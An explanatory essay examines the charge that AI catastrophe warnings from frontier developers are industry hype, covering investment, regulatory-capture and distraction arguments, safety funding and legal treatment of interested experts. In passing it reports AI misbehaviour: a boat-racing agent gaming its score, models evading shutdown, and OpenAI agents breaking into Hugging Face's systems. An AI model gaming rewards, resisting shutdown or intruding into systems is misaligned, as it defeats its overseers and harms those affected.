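# The claim that AI catastrophe warnings are industry hype, and how courts treat interested experts

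## What the charge claims and where it is made

Some of the people who build the most powerful AI systems say publicly that the technology could kill enormous numbers of people, do vast economic damage or permanently escape human control. Dangers on this scale are called catastrophic risks. The hype charge is the critics' reply that these speakers overstate the danger because they gain by it. Those who warn often answer with the counter-charge that people dismiss the risk because regulation would cost them money.

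A warning about AI and the charge that such warnings are hype both appeared within two days in October 2025. On the 13th, in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025) compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that this time the light goes on and the creatures are real. Clark is a co-founder and the head of policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI. He said he was "deeply afraid" because Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool, and because AI systems were beginning to write some of the code that goes into their successors. He also recalled a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, in which a program playing a boat-racing game never finished the race because it could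 score more by circling and repeatedly setting its boat on fire.

In the same essay, Clark expressed great confidence in the product. He expected AI to go farther than almost anyone thinks, and he mentioned that developers had spent tens of billions of dollars that year on the strength of that prediction. He wanted the public to force companies to share data on jobs, mental health and systems whose goals depart from what people want. He also accused unnamed others of spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade people that AI is only a tool.

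David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar" and a venture capitalist with investments of his own, replied on X the next day. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest firms, shapes the rules for its own benefit. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

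The dispute centered on a California law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protects employees who report problems. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help everyone. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, and that startups are among its most important customers.

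That is a good answer about startups and SB 53, but a weaker one to the rest of what Sacks wrote, which concerned a wave of state bills. It also leaves open whether a law could suit Anthropic better than it suits the other companies above the threshold.

Almost everyone who joined the dispute had a stake in it. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", and Fortune (2025) noted that his firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* suggested that many of the industry's fiercest critics would agree with Sacks that Clark's kind of talk is self-serving. But it added that the argument would have been more compelling from someone other than Sacks and his ally Elon Musk, who had found a more direct way to shape AI policy by working for the president.

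### Investment, capture and distraction

Critics use the hype charge for at least three different claims, often in the same breath.

In the investment version of the charge, a warning works as advertising. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both eyeing trillion-dollar stock-market listings. He argued that companies seeking that much capital need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that might end the species. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads a company's inflated claims about its technology. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), applied the word to the industry's own insiders. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves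 Scary Stories About AI* (2026) extends the suspicion to system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches. Companies publish these voluntarily, and OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model but left out the human prompts and interventions involved.

To prove this version, one would have to show from the behavior of investors and customers that frightening talk brings in more money than cheerful talk would have. Showing that a company gave warnings and then raised a lot of money isn't enough, because AI companies raised a lot of money in these years whatever their leaders said about extinction.

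Sacks prefers the capture version, which he repeated in August 2026. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, laid out the steps in the argument: Anthropic uses fear to persuade the government to pass stringent rules, only Anthropic can easily comply with them, and the rules then eliminate startups and open-source models as competitors. Amodei replied that his company tries to write proposals that slow frontier developers down and favor smaller rivals, with exemptions based on revenue or on the cost of training a model. The evidence for or against this version is in the text of the rules and the accounts of the firms that have to obey them, which would show who pays and who leaves the market. The investment version could be true even if the capture version is false, because a company can profit from seeming dangerous without wanting any law.

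Some of the charge's most vocal supporters also make a complaint that contradicts the regulatory capture version of it. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that when President Trump called AI takeover a "hoax" in September 2026, he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump meant this as a comment on the executives' business sense, but companies are not capturing the regulator if the rules they ask for would ruin them.

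Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made the distraction version of the charge in a 2023 interview for Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. Baker called the warnings "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and complained that talk of hypothetical extinction draws the public and regulators away from harms already under way, such as exploited labor, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. Gary Marcus, a writer who takes many AI risks seriously, likewise says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that he thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse.

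This version doesn't require anyone to profit, since someone sincere and unpaid could distract a legislature with warnings of catastrophe just as well. It does require showing that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. That isn't obvious, because lawmakers who are worried about AI may regulate it more broadly. Clark's essay also doesn't fit the theory well, since two of the three things he wanted companies to disclose, the effects on jobs and on mental health, are present harms.

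### What the speaker believes

People who make the charge also disagree about whether the speakers are sincere, and the harshest version is that they are lying. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, took this position in 2023. According to Business Insider's summary, he believed large technology companies were lying about some risks to bring on strict regulation and shut out competitors. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a widely read post, in which he wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*), and he and his podcast co-hosts floated the idea of a coordinated "psyop" (Zachary Basu 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

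An accusation of lying requires evidence that people say one thing in public and another in private. This could be internal messages or the testimony of a former colleague who heard executives laugh about their public warnings. A motive to lie is not enough, because honest people can have the same motive.

Most critics who have thought about it make a milder claim, that the belief is sincere but shaped by interest. Serazio called the warnings part of the sell "intentional or not". Seymour wrote that he did not doubt the good faith of Coxon or of Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon and put the chance of AI-driven extinction within ten years above 10 percent. In 2023 the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff told Popular Science of the people who warn, "They mean well. Most of them." If the belief is sincere, private messages would match public statements, so searching emails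 would not show whether interest had shaped it. It is more useful to check whether people with the same knowledge and no shares in the company hold the same view, and whether a given speaker's estimate of the danger changed when the speaker's finances did.

Selection is another possible explanation, and it requires neither lying nor self-deception. Firms hire, and donors fund, people who already believe the warnings. Clark's history fits this fairly well. He and Amodei were writing about the burning boat in December 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic's valuation caused their worry. But fear of AI was also part of the reason OpenAI was founded, as Seymour noted, and an organization that starts from a fear will tend to attract people who share it. A test for selection would look at what employees thought before they arrived and what happened to applicants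 who disagreed.

Selection is compatible with every speaker being honest and quite possibly right, but it makes the number of speakers who agree a poor guide to the risk. If a company hired only people who already put the risk of extinction above 10 percent, a survey would find that its whole staff held that view. An outsider would learn about the company's hiring from that result, but nothing about AI. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he wasn't lying, but it is little evidence against selection.

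### Who gives the warnings

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and Baker's institute published a critical response. On 30 May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it. The signatories listed by Goudarzi (2023) include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto whose work underlies much of modern AI. Baker and Rushkoff were responding to the Center's statement.

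The hype charge fits some signers much better than others because they had different things to gain. It fits company leaders best, since they own shares, raise money and lobby. By September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk were all calling for more government oversight. Staff such as Hubinger usually depend on the same company for their pay, though they don't set its strategy. An employee who leaves, as Coxon did, gives up at least the salary.

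The investment version of the charge makes little sense for researchers and advocates who live on grants, since they have no product, so critics accuse them of serving their donors instead. Eva Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, described Sacks's claim that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" was turning Americans against AI. The charge is hardest to apply to academics who warn without any evident stake in a developer or a grant, but this group is smaller and less clearly defined than it sounds. Hinton, for example, had worked at Google until that spring.

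### Where credibility counts

In ordinary life, people use intuition to decide how much to discount what interested speakers say. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark* that he tends to ignore grand predictions from AI companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but takes Clark more seriously than most because of the quality of Clark's newsletter. American institutions have to make the same kind of judgment, under quite different rules in legislatures, trials and constitutional challenges to laws.

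Legislatures have hardly any rules about witnesses with a stake in the subject. Committees choose whom to hear and decide how much to believe. In December 2025, for example, Tarun Chhabra gave a Senate subcommittee a statement, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), as Anthropic's head of national security. He described his employer as the fourth-most valuable private company in the world, so his affiliation was clear. If a senator suspects such a witness of promoting the company's interests, the main remedy is to invite another witness with different interests.

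Trials are stricter about who may give opinions. Ordinary witnesses mostly have to stick to what they saw and heard, while expert witnesses may give opinions because they have special knowledge, and one side usually pays them. Marcus made a similar distinction when he defended Coxon against attacks on his character. He argued that Coxon's three years inside OpenAI and Anthropic put him in a position to say what people there think, but that some of his other claims were outside his expertise.

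Courts ask whether the judge or jury may hear a piece of evidence at all, which is its admissibility, and how much it counts once they have heard it, which is its weight. Willison's habit of ignoring the companies resembles a ruling on admissibility, and his exception for Clark is a judgment of weight. American courts mostly treat a witness's financial stake as a matter of weight. Lawyers call such a stake a source of bias, meaning a relationship or interest that might lead a witness to slant testimony, knowingly or not. A lawyer who shows the jury that a witness owns shares in Anthropic therefore doesn't have to prove that the witness lied.

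In a constitutional challenge, someone asks a court to strike down a law. For example, if a state ordered frontier developers to publish their safety plans, one of them might sue on the ground that the order violates its freedom of speech. Whether models like that developer's could help somebody cause mass death is a legislative fact, which is a general fact about the world on which a law or legal rule rests. It differs from a fact about the parties, such as whether the developer published its plan on time. Judges can draw legislative facts from hearing records, reports and academic studies as well as from witnesses, so a court may consider a warning that an executive gave to a committee even if nobody has cross-examined the executive.

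How much the state must prove depends on the test the court applies. Under intermediate scrutiny, which is common in speech cases, the court asks whether the law advances an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The state must also show that the harm it fears is more than conjecture, and a challenger could argue that the evidence of harm came from people who stood to gain by it.

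## The case that companies profit from warning about their own products

Companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, observed that even the nuclear power industry always minimized the risk of a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks AI companies gain by emphasizing danger therefore has to explain why AI is different. Critics have proposed four mechanisms, each of which could operate without the others.

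### Danger as a sign of power

A frontier developer has to raise enormous sums before anyone knows what its next model will do. Investors and customers can't check its promises, and they have learned to distrust boasting. A warning that the technology might kill everyone implies that it is extremely capable, but sounds like an admission rather than a boast. "Doomsaying is great marketing", the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark in 2023. He thought the warnings would lead businesses to conclude that anyone who failed to adopt AI would be left behind, and governments to conclude that they had better not let China get there first. A 2023 editorial in Nature similarly argued that the image of an all-powerful machine sets nations competing to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

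Serazio summarized the argument with a joke that if AI can end civilization, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". But when he studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, he found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. AI companies therefore seem to prefer reassurance when they advertise to the general public. Talk of extinction might still persuade investors, recruits or ministers, but critics rarely say which of these audiences they mean.

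Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 stock-market listing warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the company ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). The warning is better evidence of legal caution than of a sales technique, because American securities law requires a prospectus to disclose serious risks, and a company whose founders talk about extinction in public could hardly leave that risk out.

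Vinsel calls a related process "criti-hype", which Jacobin quotes him defining as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic accepts the company's claims about how powerful the technology is, but calls it terrible instead of wonderful. The critic gets attention, and the company gets an independent voice saying its product is as powerful as it claims. Vinsel was complaining mainly about academics. In a 2024 piece summarized in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he criticized researchers who deplore the harms of technology but choose to study the newest hyped inventions, which have too few users to do much harm.

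Seymour thinks that industry insiders now play both parts. Researchers say that a language model has "goals" because talking this way helps them predict what it will do, but in his view this is no more literal than saying that a thermostat has goals. He argues that in the extinction story, these goals become real causes that produce further goals, such as not being switched off, and the audience comes away believing that the company has built something with a will. This part of his argument is weak, because a model that reliably evades shutdown will do the same damage whether or not it "wants" anything.

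His point about who should build AI is better. Insiders justify their work by arguing that if conscientious people don't develop these systems, worse people will. That argument turns a general warning about AI into a reason to fund one company. Anthropic comes close to conceding this. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". Customers won't pay extra for safety unless they believe in the danger, so a company that competes on safety has a commercial reason to describe the danger vividly, even if the description is entirely true.

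### Restricted access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it said had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public but gave access to a limited group of business customers, which reportedly included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase. On the Core Memory podcast, Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "fear-based marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling shelters for $100 million, but only to customers the bomb-maker chose (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*).

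According to this argument, a company that says its model is dangerous has a respectable reason to refuse most buyers. Scarcity supports a high price. Firms that get access early can fix their own systems before anyone else has the model, which gives excluded firms good reason to want access too. Restricting access also makes it harder for rivals to train cheap imitations on the model's answers, a practice known as distillation.

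Altman added that some of the safety concerns were legitimate, but he thought that certain people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group and that fear was the best way to justify it. He described an incentive but did not show how strong it was. Every company that Anthropic turned away was a lost sale, so restricting access makes money only if the premium from the chosen customers exceeds what the others would have paid. An honest company with a dangerous hacking tool would restrict it too, so any judgment of Anthropic's motive depends largely on whether Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic said.

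The accusation is also awkward coming from Altman, because if warnings from the head of an AI company are marketing, his own were too. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, and in 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

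### Rules that cost rivals more

The capture argument draws on older economics. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. The gains go to a few firms, which gives them a strong reason to lobby, while the costs are spread across a large public that barely notices them. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit even from a measure that makes its own production more expensive. If a rule burdens rivals more heavily, they raise prices or leave, and the market price rises. When the price rises by more than the firm's own cost per unit, the firm earns more on each unit, and its total profit rises as long as it doesn't lose too many sales.

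Safety rules could have this effect because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. A hypothetical rule that cost every developer $10 million a year would take about 0.015 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cited. The same rule would take half the revenue of a startup that brings in $20 million. An exemption like the one in SB 53 would spare the startup, but a company with revenue of $600 million, just above the threshold, would still pay about 1.7 percent, more than a hundred times Anthropic's share.

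Bruce Yandle's 1983 account of "bootleggers and Baptists" explains how rules that benefit particular businesses win support. Baptists backed laws against Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked the same laws because they closed legal sellers for a day. Politicians could use the Baptists' moral arguments to justify laws that pleased the bootleggers. The theory doesn't require the two groups to conspire, and it works best when the Baptists are sincere. In AI, safety researchers would be the Baptists and frontier developers the bootleggers, although somebody like Amodei could be both. Yandle's account doesn't address whether Sunday drinking did any harm, and a rule can be good even if a capture theorist is entirely right about who gains from it.

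Andrew Ng has argued for years that warnings of AI catastrophe are really aimed at open models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. He told an Australian newspaper in 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with these models, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he thought licensing AI would "crush innovation". In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), a letter in The Batch, he added that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to "gin up investor interest".

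The dispute over open models intensified in July 2026. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), executives of Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned officials in Washington that Chinese firms were catching up by distilling American models. There was talk of banning open models, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded with an open letter. A ban would have helped Anthropic and OpenAI. But their complaint was about copying, an ordinary commercial grievance, so the episode shows that they had an interest in restricting open models, but not that talk of extinction served that interest.

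Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the funder Open Philanthropy, replied to the capture argument in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation from October 2023. He said that rules aimed at the most powerful models would put costs specifically on companies with vast resources, and so would favor startups and independent researchers. Several experts Politico interviewed disagreed, including Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, who expected only a few companies to be able to meet licensing requirements. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic's Jack Clark had opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition would be odd if Anthropic hoped to benefit from licensing. Kahn accepts that large firms find compliance easier, but points out that San Francisco regulates restaurants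 heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them.

### Attention to the future

Kayser-Bril's comparison with tobacco starts in December 1953, when executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They decided to ask for more evidence about smoking rather than fight the scientific findings directly, and other industries copied them. He argues that AI companies have found a better method, filling the debate with harms that haven't happened. In a trial in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube still made the older argument that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. The contrast between the two methods is revealing, but it fits Google, which owns YouTube and whose AI chief signed the extinction statement, much better than it fits Meta, which has not been a leading voice for such warnings.

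Calo explained that companies would prefer to focus on future risks because dealing with biased systems, surveillance or lost jobs costs money now and annoys shareholders. By contrast, he expected "mitigating the risk of extinction" to amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, told Nature that letters from technology leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, thought the narrative of the March 2023 letter calling for a pause benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the letter. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

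All of this assumes that attention is scarce. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that people in Washington feel they get "one shot" at technology policy before Congress moves on. Kayser-Bril cites official American and European papers on AI risk from 2016 and 2021, which did not mention the collapse of society, and contrasts them with September 2023, when European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the language of the extinction statement. But ChatGPT appeared between those dates, and officials might have revised their lists of risks without prompting from executives. The European Union then passed its AI Act in 2024, with rules for both present-day uses such as hiring and the most capable models.

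*AGI Hype*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes the incentive more formally. It considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, will arrive and whether lawmakers focus on it.

| | Lawmakers concentrate on today's AI | Lawmakers concentrate on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | Effect on companies unclear | Effect on companies unclear |
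| AGI doesn't arrive | Companies face real limits | Companies sell ordinary AI under loose rules |

The post concludes that any company should want lawmakers to concentrate on AGI. But the company benefits only in the bottom row, where the warnings are wrong. A company that really expected AGI within a few years would give that row little weight and expect little gain from the strategy. If the distraction is deliberate, then, it fits executives who privately doubt what they say in public, though executives could also benefit from it without intending to.

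People who make the hype charge want different things. Seymour, Kayser-Bril and the researchers at AI Now and Baker's institute come from the left or from the study of technology's social effects, and they want companies to answer for the harm they already cause. Sacks wants fewer rules. Altman sells a competing product, and Ng wants open models to stay legal and cheap. Their predictions also conflict, because a successful capture strategy produces strict rules and a successful distraction strategy produces weak ones. Both strategies could succeed together only if the rules were strict about what small rivals find difficult and lax about present harms. Raji feared that combination, but most people who make the charge don't specify it.

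### The money behind outside researchers

Critics who accuse outside researchers of serving their donors point first to the biggest funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

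| Recipient | Year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | Politico |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | 2019 and 2021 | $97 million | Politico |
| First Horizon fellows in government and think tanks | 2022 | nearly $3 million | Politico |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | $5.2 million | Politico |
| RAND, for AI and biosecurity | 2023 | $15.5 million | Politico |
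| Resolution, a new AI alignment group | 2026 | $160 million | Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research | 2026, over two years | more than $70 million | Coefficient Giving |
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | 2026, over three years | $68 million | Coefficient Giving |

The fellowships drew the sharpest criticism. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped create, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks by October 2023. One had come straight from OpenAI to the office of a senator drafting a licensing plan. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that the program pursues no particular policy goals and doesn't screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. But according to an August 2022 document that Politico found, the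 program would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it didn't expect any particular worldview.

People also move between the funder, the companies and the groups that check on them. In 2023 an Open Philanthropy program officer sat on Anthropic's board, though Levine said that he had no financial interest in the company, and the funder's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, described his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that an accountant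 with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. On the right, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likened METR and similar groups to what it calls the censorship industry, partly because of their staff's political views. Gyges's criticism is more serious because friendship with the people being inspected can directly affect the quality of an inspection.

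The funders have also held shares in Anthropic. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021 and promised to put any returns into philanthropy. He and Tuna moved the stake, by now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine's (2026) *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Levine declined to name the nonprofit. In a post on X, Bass (2026) made the unconfirmed claims that it is the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, that the stake is worth $7.7 billion, and that METR and much of the safety movement therefore depend on Anthropic's success.

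TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* makes a more careful version of the argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One of them, Redwood, is funded by philanthropy, and much of the next wave of philanthropic money will come from shares in AI companies. Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If AI shares fell sharply, the budget for checking on AI companies would fall too.

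Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, denies that it is the "Anthropic Foundation". He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that groups like Redwood wouldn't exist without philanthropy and that nobody should want the companies to regulate themselves. Levine called the idea that money motivates the funders or their grantees "misguided". RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. Tuna has noted, in remarks published by Stanford PACS, that Coefficient directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025. Anthropic is putting 5 percent of its shares into a charitable fund and says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that none of that equity will pay for lobbying or political giving.

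These replies mostly address personal gain and editorial control, so the structural dependence remains. But it isn't clear that this dependence would make anyone exaggerate. A researcher whose grant depends on Anthropic's share price has a motive to go easy on Anthropic, and has a motive to predict extinction only if such predictions raise the share price. Bass's argument therefore works only if warnings of danger help sell the product. The outsiders' behavior also doesn't fit the argument very well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed. More than 100 people protested at its headquarters on the day it went public. Moskovitz himself says that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

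A simpler worry is that safety researchers need the danger to keep seeming worth studying. MATS, a program that trains them in cohorts of around 100, reports that over 80 percent of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Someone who has built a career on a risk will find it hard to conclude that the risk is small, whoever pays their salary. The same is true of researchers in most fields.

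### What the case has to show

The hype charge holds only if companies benefit from their warnings, which can be checked in investment and lobbying records, and if that benefit explains the warnings better than sincere belief does. Much of the evidence fits both explanations, because a company that feared its own model would also talk about extinction, restrict access and ask for rules. *AGI Hype* concedes that nobody can present evidence about the industry's intentions. That is too pessimistic, because a company that believed its warnings would sometimes act differently from one that only wanted to profit from them.

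Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* asks why somebody who thinks the world is on the edge of extreme danger would propose such timid policies, and says the mismatch makes his warnings easy to dismiss as hype. The mismatch is better evidence for the hype claim than a share price is, but Amodei's explanation was that transparency rules were both the prudent first step and the politically possible one. In September 2026 he also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which is harder to call timid.

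Even if the belief came first, critics can still ask why a company lets its staff publicize it, since employers often prefer that employees keep their beliefs to themselves. Seymour was struck that Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, could warn of extinction with what looked to him like official approval. If such warnings drove customers away, one would expect Anthropic's managers to discourage them, unless they thought the public needed to know.

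## The case that the warnings are sincere and costly to give

People who defend the warnings usually start by pointing out that the fear is much older than any company that could profit from it. In a 1951 lecture, when only a handful of electronic computers existed, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime German codes, reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

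Good is an awkward example, since the same paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Later writers were less ambivalent. By 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a superintelligent machine that is given the goal of making paperclips and converts the Earth into paperclip factories, and in 2014 his book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wide audience. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded a research institute in 2000 to build superhuman AI, then decided within a few years that building it would be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to control it. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, became prominent for his warnings only in 2014. Google had already bought the AI company DeepMind by then, so his warnings didn't predate the industry, but a professor of AI had more to gain from enthusiasm than from alarm.

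Some founders also voiced the fear before they founded their AI companies. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Altman published his 2015 warning about such machines ten months before OpenAI was announced. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer the hype charge in an online supplement, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*. They recall telling Altman and Musk that their plan to co-found OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Before Amodei joined OpenAI, they also advised him against his push to make AI systems ever larger.

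These dates show that the industry did not invent the fear. But they also fit the selection explanation very well, because early belief in dangerous superintelligence may be why these people founded AI companies. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. If that is right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped bring into AI some of the people he was trying to stop. The founders' agreement with one another would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them took the idea from the same few writers.

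A company can benefit from an idea even if the idea is old and sincere. Serazio and Kayser-Bril, for instance, need only show that companies now benefit from talk of extinction, so the fact that Turing raised the idea first doesn't affect their arguments.

### What the speakers gave up

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker sacrifices something to give it. The usual examples are three departures from AI companies, which involved quite different sacrifices.

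Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. His financial sacrifice was probably small. Google had bought the three-person company he formed with two students for $44 million a decade earlier, and he told an interviewer that he was getting too old for detailed technical work. He also didn't need the fame, since he had already won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

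Hinton had believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he said that he no longer thought so and that part of him regretted his life's work. He had spent decades developing neural networks before he came to fear AI, so Google cannot have hired him for that fear. The selection of already alarmed employees is therefore a poor explanation of the field's most famous warning. Hinton is only one person, though, and other pioneers, such as Yann LeCun, looked at the same systems and were not alarmed.

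Daniel Kokotajlo took a much larger financial risk. He worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, and threatened in its paperwork to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, believing he was giving up about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released former employees from the promise.

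In the end, Kokotajlo didn't have to pay for refusing to sign. That hardly weakens the evidence of his sincerity, which depends on what he expected when he refused. The episode also shows that OpenAI was willing to threaten people to keep them from criticizing it, which would be strange if every alarming statement by an insider helped sales. A defender of the hype charge can reply that companies like warnings that AI is dangerous, which may flatter every developer, but hate warnings that a particular company is reckless, which in OpenAI's case send customers and recruits to Anthropic.

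Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 reached far more people than either of these. His first post had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, after spending most of the previous three years at OpenAI. He said he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills.

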